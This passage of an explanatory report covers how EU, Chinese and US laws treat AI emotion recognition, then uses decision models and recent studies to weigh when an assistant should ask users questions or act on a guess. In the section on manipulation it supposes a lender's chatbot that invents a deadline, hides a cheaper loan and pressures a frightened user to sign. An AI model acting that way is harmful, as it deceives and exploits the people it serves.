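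Even when an exception applies, an employer has to consider whether a less intrusive method, such as asking the worker, would achieve the same purpose. If a crane operator can reliably report before a shift that they are too upset to work, the employer will struggle to justify a sensor. A sensor is easier to justify if the operator would lose pay by reporting this, although changing the pay rule might solve that problem more cheaply.

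This ban does not cover an employer's mood analysis of staff emails, because the analysis uses only text. Another part of the Act may still apply, because it classes AI for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour as high-risk.

### High-risk status elsewhere, and the duty to tell people

In other settings, the Act permits emotion recognition but treats all of it as high-risk under Annex III, the list of sensitive uses. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not specify whether a voice system's accuracy should be measured against observers' labels or the speakers' own reports, so a reviewer should ask which one the provider used.

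These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. Only one of the standards had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an updated research briefing.

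Under the amended Act, a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A call-centre vendor could therefore sell an emotion detector before December 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

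The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). No final version appears to have followed by early December, and the draft is still the best available guide to how the Commission will treat particular products. Having a human make the final decision does not change a system's status. The exemption for minor tasks excludes systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate someone's personal characteristics or behaviour, so it will rarely cover software that scores a person's mood.

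The duty to inform people is already in force. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required deployers of emotion recognition systems to tell everyone exposed to them, children included. In its final European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the Commission explains what this involves:

- The notice has to come no later than the first exposure, and it has to be clear and accessible to people with disabilities.
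- It can be written, spoken or an icon. The Commission's example is a message before a computer game starts, telling players that a camera records their faces and captures their emotions.
- The duty also covers recordings that a system analyses later.
- The deployer must disclose that the system is operating, but the AI Act does not oblige it to explain why. Data protection law does.
- Police may be exempt when they use such systems lawfully against crime.

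These final guidelines refer to the classification guidelines for the meaning of "emotion recognition", so a duty already in force depends on examples that seem to exist only in draft. The rule for older products refers to "this Regulation" as a whole, so a vendor might argue that it also exempts older systems from the duty to inform. A deployer would be unwise to rely on that argument, because the Commission dates the duty from 2 August 2026 and a notice costs little.

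### A chatbot, a voice assistant, a smartwatch and a call centre

A chatbot that works only from text is outside all of these emotion recognition rules, whether its users are customers, employees or students. The Act requires its provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The same applies to companion apps. The European Commission notes that language-based companions are not specifically on the high-risk list, but that a companion that infers feelings during voice or video calls may be.

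A voice assistant is the hardest case to classify. If it transcribes speech, discards the audio and works only from the words, it looks much like a text chatbot. If it labels the speaker "irritated" from pitch and loudness, it is clearly an emotion recognition system. Many newer assistants fit neither description because a single model takes in the audio and produces a spoken reply. That model picks up tone of voice much as a text model picks up tone from wording, without a separate emotion detector.

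Whether that counts as emotion recognition depends on how "purpose" is interpreted. The draft guidelines use the purpose the provider defines, which would exclude an ordinary voice assistant. But a footnote in the 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices suggests that, when a company places a system on the market, being *capable* of inferring emotions may be enough. Taken literally, that would make nearly every modern voice model illegal in offices, which lawmakers almost certainly did not intend. Until a court rules, developers are safer if they ensure the assistant produces no emotion labels, train it not to comment on how people sound, and don't advertise that it "hears how you feel".

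A smartwatch that estimates its wearer's mood from heart rate or voice is high-risk under the draft guidelines, even if only the wearer sees the result. This is a strict reading, because the wearer chose the product and can ignore it, with little of the power imbalance that motivates the workplace ban. A watch that asks its wearer to pick a mood from a list and plots the answers falls outside the high-risk category because it infers nothing from biometric data. The workplace ban applies if an employer hands out watches to measure staff anxiety.

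The European Commission says that call centres are prohibited from tracking employees' emotions by voice or webcam, but not customers' emotions. The draft classification guidelines treat customer tracking as high-risk, whether the aim is to measure satisfaction, route angry callers to a human or compile statistics. In practice, the software must analyse only the customer's audio channel, and managers must not use a caller's "anger score" as an indirect way to judge the employee who took the call. Since August 2026, the centre has also had to tell callers that it uses emotion recognition, and "We record calls for training purposes" does not meet that requirement.

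### When acting on a guess becomes manipulation

An AI system can make a lawful inference and then use it unlawfully. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This prohibition does not depend on biometric data, so it can apply to a text chatbot even when no other rule described so far does.

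A lender's chatbot that infers from someone's messages that they are panicking about rent could adapt to them by shortening its explanations. But if it invents a deadline, hides a cheaper loan and presses them to sign while they are frightened, it may well meet all the article's conditions for prohibition. Many cases between these two would not meet the condition of significant harm. For example, a shopping bot that waits until a customer sounds lonely before offering them a scented candle is manipulative in the ordinary sense, but probably legal under this article.

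Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, so it doesn't protect someone merely because they are having a bad evening. Consumer law on unfair sales practices may cover some of the cases it leaves out. The European Commission warns that emotion recognition in marketing, though outside the workplace ban, can fall under Article 5(1)(a) or (b).

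### Inferred feelings as personal data

The GDPR applies to any guess about an identifiable person, whether it is based on text, voice or other data. A company needs a legal basis for making the guess and must tell people about it. A guess that someone is frustrated is ordinary personal data, but Article 9 normally forbids using special categories of data, including health and sexual orientation, without explicit consent or another listed exception.

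In August 2022, the Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that publishing data which indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, through comparison or deduction, counts as processing special category data. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to file a declaration of interests, part of which would appear online. The declaration named the person's spouse or partner, so a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation.

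An AI system that infers from someone's messages that they are probably depressed is doing something similar, but with health instead of sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it, so the company cannot defend itself by saying the guess might be wrong. Nobody has drawn an exact line between a mood and a state of health. A single note that a user sounded sad is probably ordinary personal data, but six months of such notes, kept to spot a decline, look much more like a medical record.

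Article 9 still applies when a system asks, because an answer such as "I've been depressed since March" is also health data. But asking, unlike silently guessing, gives the company a natural moment to explain why it wants to know and to seek explicit consent.

The best-known GDPR penalty for emotion inference concerned a modest and even well-meant use. In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then about €700,000. The bank's software had analysed recordings of customer calls for keywords and signs of emotion, then ranked the calls to help staff decide which dissatisfied customers to phone back. The authority found that the bank had not properly told callers about the analysis or given them a real chance to object. It also found that the bank had not properly weighed its own needs against people's rights, which the GDPR requires of companies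 that rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis.

A bank that wanted to do this today would also have to notify callers under the AI Act and keep its own employees' voices out of the analysis. It could avoid most of the trouble by asking customers at the end of each call whether they would like a call back.

### Where the law requires detection

China's Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies published rules for human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, as Latham & Watkins report, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction through text, images, audio or video. Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt unless they provide that kind of interaction.

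Article 11 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025) would have come close to making emotion inference compulsory. It required providers to be able to recognise users' states, and to assess their emotions and how dependent they were on the service. It also required a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe the draft as a response to addiction and other psychological harms.

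The final text is narrower. It appears in full in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation. The general duty to assess emotions has gone, and so has the compulsory human takeover. Article 13 now sets out a graded response:

- Providers must promptly identify safety risks that users face, while protecting their privacy.
- If they find that a user is having extreme emotional swings, they must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
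- If they find that a user is clearly in a state that threatens life or health, or is suffering a major financial loss, they must step in with help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

The duty concerning users' emotions now begins when a provider finds extreme swings, so the rules don't require it to score everyone's mood. The provider must still identify safety risks, and its safety assessments must cover how it recognises users in extreme states. It must also issue reminders when it finds signs of excessive dependence, so some of the draft's monitoring remains under different wording. The final text has providers require emergency contact details from users generally, whereas the draft asked only for those of minors and older people. Fines are much smaller than the EU's, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan even where someone has come to harm, but regulators can also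 order a service to stop.

New York and California require less. New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user *expresses*, and to refer the user to a crisis service. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, including a referral when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. From July 2027, the California law also requires operators to report each year how many referrals they made and to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation.

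In both states, the law applies because of something the user has said, which is closer to self-report than to inferring a hidden mood. An operator can comply with the law's wording without analysing anyone's voice or face, but still has to decide how to handle indirect remarks.

Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared China's draft with the two American laws and attributed the difference to how they view the user. In Xin's account, American legislators let individuals shape their own relationships with AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas Chinese regulators assume that users are vulnerable and try to protect their wider social ties. The final Chinese text moved some way towards the American position on emotions, but its rules on dependence and emergency contacts still fit Xin's description of the Chinese approach.

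Asking users about their emotions can carry legal consequences in New York, because unprompted questions about emotions are part of the state's definition of an AI companion. To qualify, a system must also remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A tax assistant therefore does not become a companion by asking "How are you feeling?" once. But an assistant that already remembers users and regularly discusses personal matters with them could come under the law if its designers add a regular emotional check-in. Unlike the EU's law, New York's also counts sentiment analysis of text as emotion recognition.

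These duties can conflict with European data protection law. If a worldwide companion app scans messages for suicidal thoughts, as New York requires, it is probably processing health data when it scans those of users in the EU. The GDPR has an exception for protecting someone's life, but it applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, a condition that someone typing coherent messages is unlikely to meet. Explicit consent at sign-up is a simpler legal basis, but the company then has to decide what to do about people who refuse.

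### Illinois's limits in therapy

Illinois took the opposite approach in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect a client's emotions or mental states, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or make treatment decisions on its own. The ban on detecting emotions covers every signal, including transcripts and voice. AI may draft treatment recommendations if the therapist reviews and approves them, and may help with work such as scheduling and notes. Fines go up to $10,000 per violation.

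The rule might keep therapists from trusting an AI's output over the client in the room, but it might also deny them help in noticing when clients get worse, which they often miss. The statute probably still allows a progress questionnaire, since the client supplies the answers and a fixed formula can score them without AI. A learned model that predicted deterioration from session recordings would be much harder to defend, even if it helped.

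The Act also bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. It does not cover a general chatbot or companion app that does not present itself as therapy, although people may tell it the same things. The law can therefore require a companion app in New York to detect distress in a message that an Illinois therapist's software would be forbidden to analyze in that way.

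### The rules by signal, setting and jurisdiction

| Signal | Setting | Jurisdiction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written words | Customer or companion chatbot | EU | Permitted; GDPR applies, more strictly to guesses about health |
| Written words | Work or education | EU | Outside the emotion ban; other high-risk rules and the GDPR may apply |
| Voice, face, heart rate or typing rhythm | Work or education | EU | Forbidden, with narrow medical and safety exceptions |
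| Voice | Call-centre customers | EU | Permitted with notice; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Heart rate or voice | Consumer smartwatch | EU | High-risk in the draft guidelines; duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Eyes and posture | Detecting a drowsy driver | EU | Outside the definition of emotion recognition |
| Any | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | EU | Forbidden |
| Any | Service with continuing emotional interaction | China | Must identify safety risks and respond to extreme emotional swings |
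| Any | Customer service without such interaction | China | Outside the 2026 measures |
| Expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm | Companion chatbot | New York, California | Must have a protocol and refer the user to crisis services |
| Any | Licensed therapy | Illinois | AI may not detect emotions or mental states |

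## Deciding when to ask, when to act on a guess and when to invite correction

Even a lawful guess may be a poor basis for action, and a question that would settle the matter may burden the user more than it helps. A designer can choose between acting on a guess and asking by estimating how well each would turn out on average. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) showed how to do this for the scheduling program LookOut. Researchers have since applied the same calculation to language models, which have to estimate many of the numbers themselves.

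### From a probability to a decision

LookOut began with a probability that the user wanted to schedule something. A text classifier, first trained on about 1,000 emails, estimated it from the wording of each message. Horvitz then gave every outcome a *utility*, a number for how good it would be for the user. The expected utility of acting is the average of the two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

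expected utility of acting = p × (utility if wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility if unwanted)

Doing nothing and asking have formulas of the same form, and the program picks the option with the highest result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0.2 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wanted help and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. LookOut should then do nothing when p is below one third, ask when p is between one third and three quarters, and open the calendar when p is higher. Without the option of asking, it would open the calendar whenever p exceeded 57 per cent.

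These thresholds shift with the user's situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is absorbed in another task, so the program should be more certain before it acts. It should act on weaker evidence when the user is in a hurry, because a failure to help then does more harm. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

An assistant that has already received a request usually can't do nothing, so it has to choose between acting on its best guess and asking. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong guess instead of the right one, and c the cost of the question to the user. Acting loses L with probability 1 − p, an average loss of (1 − p)L. Asking always costs c but prevents that loss, provided the user answers accurately. The assistant should therefore ask if

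(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the assistant reading the 1 a.m. message is 70 per cent confident that the programmer wants the script running tonight and 30 per cent confident that they want the underlying fault repaired. The right response is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one is worth 2. Asking first leads to the right response but lowers its value by 1. Acting on the guess is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 on average, and asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so asking is better. Acting would be the better choice only if the assistant were more than 87.5 per cent confident.

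The result is only as good as the estimate of p, and overestimating p loses more here than underestimating it. An assistant that believes it is right 90 per cent of the time, but is right only 70 per cent of the time, will act and get 7.6 when asking would have yielded 9. If it believes 70 per cent and the true figure is 90, it will ask and get 9 when acting would have yielded 9.2.

Some designers use a simpler rule, such as asking whenever confidence is below 80 per cent. This ignores both the stakes and the burden of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such rules in *Value of Information*, using a guessing game with two kinds of target. Identifying one of 100 animals was worth 1 point, and identifying one of 15 diseases from a real patient's chat with a doctor was worth 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best confidence threshold was 90 per cent when the penalty for each question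 was small, but 50 per cent when it was ten times as large. At twenty times the small penalty, it was best to ask nothing.

Dong and colleagues' method compares the expected gain from each question with the penalty for asking it. Across several tasks, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its failures in the guessing game came when the penalty was high. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while a system that never asked scored 0, so it was still asking questions that were not worth the penalty. The models' confidence was also less accurate for diseases than for animals. Overrating the benefit of an answer does little harm when questions are almost no burden, but it becomes a serious error when each question is a real burden.

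### When the user can correct a mistake

The user can often correct the assistant's first response by replying, "No, I meant the other thing," which the calculation so far leaves out. If having to read and correct a wrong response reduces the value to the user by 1.5, acting first yields 10 in 70 per cent of cases and 8.5 in the rest. The average is 9.55, which is better than the 9 from asking.

Acting on a guess burdens fewer users than asking everyone, because only those the assistant misread need to correct it. If users reliably correct mistakes, acting first is better whenever (1 − p) × (burden of a correction) is less than c, where p is the assistant's confidence in its guess and c is the burden of a question. If a correction is 1.5 times as burdensome as a question, acting first is better at any confidence above one third.

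Horvitz therefore tried to make LookOut's mistakes less disruptive. If the user ignored an offer of help, the program withdrew it after a while, sooner if it had estimated that the offer was unlikely to be welcome. If it could not identify the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz called this "doing less" but doing it correctly. The 1 a.m. assistant could similarly run the script on a copy of the database and list the records the script skipped. If the programmer wanted the fault repaired, this would delay them by a few minutes but lose no data.

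The advantage of acting first disappears if mistakes are permanent or users don't correct them. Asking becomes less attractive if the answers are unreliable. The table shows how the example changes in these cases, with confidence still at 70 per cent and the penalty for asking still at 1.

| Circumstances | Act on the guess | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No correction possible | 7.6 | 9 |
| Users correct every mistake, at a cost of 1.5 | 9.55 | 9 |
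| Users correct half of the mistakes | 8.58 | 9 |
| A wrong guess destroys data (worth −50 instead of 2) | −8 | 9 |
| No correction possible, and 80 per cent of answers are accurate | 7.6 | 7.4 |

Acting first is better than asking only if users correct at least 72 per cent of the mistakes. In the lost-data case, the assistant would need to be more than 98 per cent confident to act without asking. The rule changes slightly for the last row, where a proportion q of answers is accurate. Asking then raises the chance of a right response from p to q, so the assistant should ask if (q − p)L > c. In this example, q has to be above 82.5 per cent.

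People's corrections can be less informative than designers expect. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 participants play an operator working with an AI planning agent. The participants knew facts missing from the agent's records, such as that a van had to be back by ten o'clock. After a wrong plan, 43 per cent of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact needed to correct it. A language model playing the operator with ordinary instructions left the fact out only 7 per cent of the time.

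A vague "that's wrong" is still much better than silence. If 57 per cent of rejections explain the problem and each vague one leads to another round that subtracts 1.5, acting first yields about 9.2 in the running example, still slightly more than asking. But some users will accept the wrong response and leave, and the assistant gets nothing from them. Tang and colleagues' participants were shown the relevant facts and told to accept or reject plans, so they probably objected more often than a tired customer would.

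### How REVOIR estimates the value of a question

In the running example, the designer supplied all the numbers. With an open-ended request, the assistant has to work out for itself what the user might mean, how good each response would be, and how the user would answer a question it has not asked yet. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, presented a method called REVOIR, which uses a language model to estimate all of this without extra training. It works as follows:

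1. The language model writes down several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. REVOIR scales the scores to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
2. The model drafts a response and scores it against each possible intent. The weighted average of these scores, minus the cost to the user, is the value of acting. If the user will be able to correct the response, the model also simulates the correction and adds the value of a second attempt.
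3. The model writes several possible questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user with each intent would give, revises the probabilities, drafts a new response and scores it. The average score, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking.
4. If asking has the higher value, the assistant asks the best question and returns to the first step with the user's answer. Otherwise it responds.

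For the 1 a.m. message, the assistant could ask "Does this have to run tonight?" Simulated users who want a quick fix say yes and the others say no, so the assistant learns which response is right. If it asked "Is this getting frustrating?" instead, both kinds of user would say yes. The probabilities would stay at 70 and 30 per cent, and the assistant would do what it would have done without asking. This question therefore yields 7.6 − 1 = 6.6, less than the 7.6 from not asking.

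REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. It also takes many calls to the language model for each reply, which a designer might accept before a long automated task but not in ordinary chat.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on two tasks. The first, CondAmbigQA, contains 2,000 factual questions with more than one reasonable meaning, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. In the second, ADAPT, the assistant has to make breakfast in a text-based simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Its score is the percentage of these preferences it satisfies.

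In the kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences after about two questions. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task, meaning that they gave it further training on when to ask, satisfied 43 to 44 per cent after nearly ten. The higher REVOIR figure comes from users whose own preference profiles were among the examples in the prompt. The results for the other users are a better guide to how the method would treat a stranger:

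| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 29% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 43% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 51% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without example profiles | 50% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 56% | 2.0 |
| Assistant told all the preferences | 66% | 0 |

Even an assistant that knew every preference satisfied only two-thirds of them, so part of the difficulty was the cooking itself. REVOIR's success also depended heavily on how it represented its beliefs, because a sound rule for weighing questions is of little use when the beliefs that go into it are poor. The version in the table estimated a separate probability for each preference. A version that compared complete lists of preferences, without examples, scored 33 to 36 per cent, no better than an ordinary prompted agent.

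Language models also played the users in both tasks, which makes the results less certain. In a check on the factual questions, human readers and the simulated user agreed about whether the final answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, mostly ones in which the simulated user had accepted the answer. When it had rejected the answer, people agreed in only 8 of 18 cases, so it was harder to please than a person. But it was also more helpful, because it was instructed to clarify its meaning in a sentence whenever it rejected an answer, which Tang and colleagues' participants often did not do.

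Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a less attentive simulated user, who answered one question in five with something like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR kept most of its advantage. This suggests that occasional unhelpful answers do limited harm, but it provides little evidence about people who find the questions annoying and leave.

### Why reducing uncertainty is the wrong target

Many earlier methods choose the question expected to reduce the assistant's uncertainty the most, and keep asking until it is confident enough. This rewards the assistant for learning things even when they don't affect its response. For example, asking the programmer to rate their frustration from 1 to 10 could remove a great deal of uncertainty about their mood without helping the assistant choose between the two repairs.

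Nguyen-Hien and colleagues showed that this approach is a special case of their own. If REVOIR is rewarded only for assigning a high probability to the user's true intent, and not for a good response, it chooses questions purely to reduce uncertainty. They compared this variant with the original on the ambiguous factual questions, using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The original's best score was 0.553 out of 1, after 5.6 questions on average. The variant asked as many as nine questions and never scored above 0.540.

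The difference was larger when users could correct a wrong answer. With the most generous limits on message length, REVOIR cut its questions from 5.6 to 2.6 and relied on 1.3 corrections per conversation, with about the same score as before. Another method, which asked questions until its uncertainty was low enough, went from 3.9 questions to 9.9 and still needed about two corrections. It could not take into account that a correction might burden the user less than another question.

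REVOIR's gains in accuracy were modest. The same small model scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and 0.619 when it was given the correct answer and only had to rephrase it. The stronger argument for the method is that it got similar or better answers while bothering the user less.

Sometimes the best reply covers several possible meanings instead of asking or guessing. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did some reasoning first, it scored higher by answering directly than with any of the questioning methods. It gave long answers, such as one listing the actors from four versions of the Santa film. The scoring did not penalise length, which favoured these answers, but a user may well prefer two extra lines to a question. This approach works better for information than for actions. An assistant can explain two possible repairs in one message, but it can't both exclude the faulty records from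 a live database and keep them in.

Current models are not good at identifying which questions matter. Tang and colleagues paired facts that would change the best plan with similar facts that would not. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changed the best plan, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline did not. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of those that did not. On the larger problems, the two rates were nearly the same. In the main group of larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly eleven questions per task but learned only 37 per cent of the facts that mattered.

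Letting a model think for longer does not solve this. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low". It seems to have used the extra effort to improve its answer to the question as given. Developers who want an assistant to weigh asking against guessing probably have to build that comparison in, as REVOIR does.

### Users with unusual preferences

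An assistant that maximises average utility can serve most people well and a minority very badly. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, studied this with a simple mathematical model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences about something the AI is making, such as whether an email should open with a greeting. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each person departs from their group on any given preference with a small probability, which the researchers call noise. The AI knows the sizes of the groups but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about k of the preferences and fills in the rest by guessing. The user's utility is

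U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. A question therefore costs the user as much as one wrong guess.

With ten preferences, a 70/30 split between the groups and 10 per cent noise, an AI that asks nothing should assume that everyone belongs to the majority. It then gets an average of nine preferences right for majority users and one for minority users, so the overall mean is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6.

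If it asks one question, the answer points to the right group 90 per cent of the time. Each of the nine remaining guesses is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which comes to 7.38 correct guesses for users in either group. A second question makes things worse:

| Questions | Majority users | Minority users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
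| 2 | 7.14 | 5.98 | 6.79 |

Minority users suffer most from the second question because the AI assumes by default that the user belongs to the majority when the two answers conflict.

Asking one question raises the average, but it leaves seven users in ten worse off by 1.62 each, while the other three gain 6.38 each. If the majority grows beyond about 80 per cent, the average is higher without the question, and a designer who looks only at the average will leave minority users at 1. A product team could do the same without noticing if it tests an assistant on typical customers and finds that the questions annoy them.

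Park and colleagues then gave more weight to the users who did worst. As that weight increased, the best number of questions in their model first rose, then fell back to zero when the weighting became extreme. This happens because questions lower utility so much in the model. Asking about every preference would make users equal, but only by leaving them all with a utility of exactly 0.

When questions are less of a burden, the result is closer to what one would expect. Park and colleagues used data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, and treated each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. Nine were best when the worst-off were given strong weight, and all ten when they were given even more. A designer who cares about fairness should therefore first try to make questions easier to answer, because that determines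 how much asking them can improve fairness.

The model leaves out correction, which could help both groups. Suppose the AI assumes the majority's tastes, and a minority user can switch all its guesses to the minority's tastes with one remark. Having to make the remark lowers that user's result by 1.5. Majority users keep their 9, minority users who speak up get 7.5, and the average is 8.55 if all of them speak up. This beats asking everyone as long as at least two in five minority users correct the guess. However, the burden falls entirely on minority users, and those who stay silent still get 1.

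Inferring emotions from text creates such minorities. Most people who write "just fix it" may be annoyed, but some write that way when they are calm, and a system that always apologises will repeatedly misjudge them. People with a diagnosis such as depression or autism, for whom models scored lower in Lubrano and colleagues' small test, may be among them. Park and colleagues' model also assumes that the AI knows how common each group is, and few developers know how many of their users sound angry when they are not.

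### When the unknown is a feeling

The asking rule works best when a mistake has an obvious consequence, such as an hour spent restoring a database. It is harder to say what a user loses when an assistant wrongly treats them as frustrated. The burden of being asked is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues treated every question as equally burdensome and acknowledged that modelling the real mental effort is an unsolved problem.

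Designers can at least measure part of the burden that questions place on users. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible's *BusyBody* describes a system that occasionally asked computer users during a training period how interruptible they were, then used their answers to predict from their computer activity how disruptive an interruption would be. A chatbot developer could similarly ask a sample of users whether a question had been worth answering. These follow-up questions also interrupt people, and those most annoyed by questions may be the least likely to respond, so the results will probably underestimate the burden.

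When feelings are involved, the burden of a question, c, can also depend on the answer. Suppose a question has a burden of 0.5 for a calm user and 4 for a frustrated one, and the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the programmer is frustrated. The average burden is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.6. This is more than the 2.4 that the programmer stands to lose from a wrong guess about the repair, so the assistant should no longer ask, even though it should have when every question had a burden of 1. A question about a feeling may also change or worsen the feeling, or draw out health information that the user would rather not have shared. These effects should also count towards c.

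An assistant asked to fix a script has to do something, but it can usually choose not to respond to a user's feelings. Suppose a reply suited to the user's mood is worth 10, one suited to the wrong mood is worth 2, and a plain, competent reply is worth 7 whatever the mood. Acting on a guess is then better than the plain reply only if the guess is right more than 62.5 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues measured a precision of 38 per cent for language models, at which acting on the guess would be worth about 5 on average, compared with 7 for the plain reply.

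Asking about the feeling would be better than giving the plain reply if the question subtracted less than 3 from the value of the exchange. But this assumes that knowing the feeling improves the reply a lot, and Lubrano and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that. If it only raises the reply's value from 7 to 7.5, asking is worse than the plain reply whenever the question subtracts more than 0.5. Asking what the user wants will usually be more useful, because the answer directly changes what the assistant does.

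Correction is also less reliable when the guess is about a feeling. The programmer won't correct an unstated guess that they are too tired for an explanation, so the assistant has to assume 7.6 rather than the 9.55 that comes from correctable mistakes.

Saying the guess aloud helps only if people are willing to contradict it, and some may not be. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), a study of automatic stress and emotion tracking, surveyed 188 people and found that many expected such systems to measure their emotional experience objectively. It also cites earlier evidence that people often defer to feedback from algorithms. Someone who half believes that the software can detect stress may accept "You seem stressed" when it is wrong, and the assistant will take their silence as agreement.

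A designer can avoid much of this by having the assistant say how it changed its reply without mentioning the suspected feeling. The assistant might write, "It's running now. I've left out the cause, but I can explain it if you want." The programmer knows whether they want an explanation and can ask for one in a word, without having to argue about whether they are tired.

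## What experiments show about asking users what they want

The worked examples so far used assumed values for how much an answer would improve the assistant's response. Experiments have measured this improvement for questions about users' requests and preferences. In most of them, a language model plays the user, because recruiting people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. Simulated users tend to be more patient and better informed than real ones, so these experiments probably overstate how much asking helps.

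### Letting a model interview the user

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested 388 people, each on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a piece of software should accept as valid. GPT-4 interviewed some participants for five minutes, using either open questions, yes-or-no questions, or made-up examples for them to judge. Others wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions in new cases, and the researchers compared these predictions with the person's actual decisions.

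Interviews gave better predictions than GPT-4 made with no information, although for email addresses only the examples made a reliable difference. Interviews also had higher final accuracy than the written paragraph in six of ten comparisons, and did better in seven of ten when the score rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in all three subjects. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding. Each group had only 20 to 30 people, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

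For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People can often judge a specific case better than they can state the rule they are using. The programmer with the failing script might give a vague answer to "How should I handle errors?" but a firm one to "This customer has no postcode. Skip the record or stop the run?"

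### Recovering what a request leaves out

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing information an assistant can recover by asking questions. The researchers removed 1 to 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. An assistant based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then questioned a simulated user who had the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The assistant then wrote a description for an image generator, and its score was the share of the missing details that this description included.

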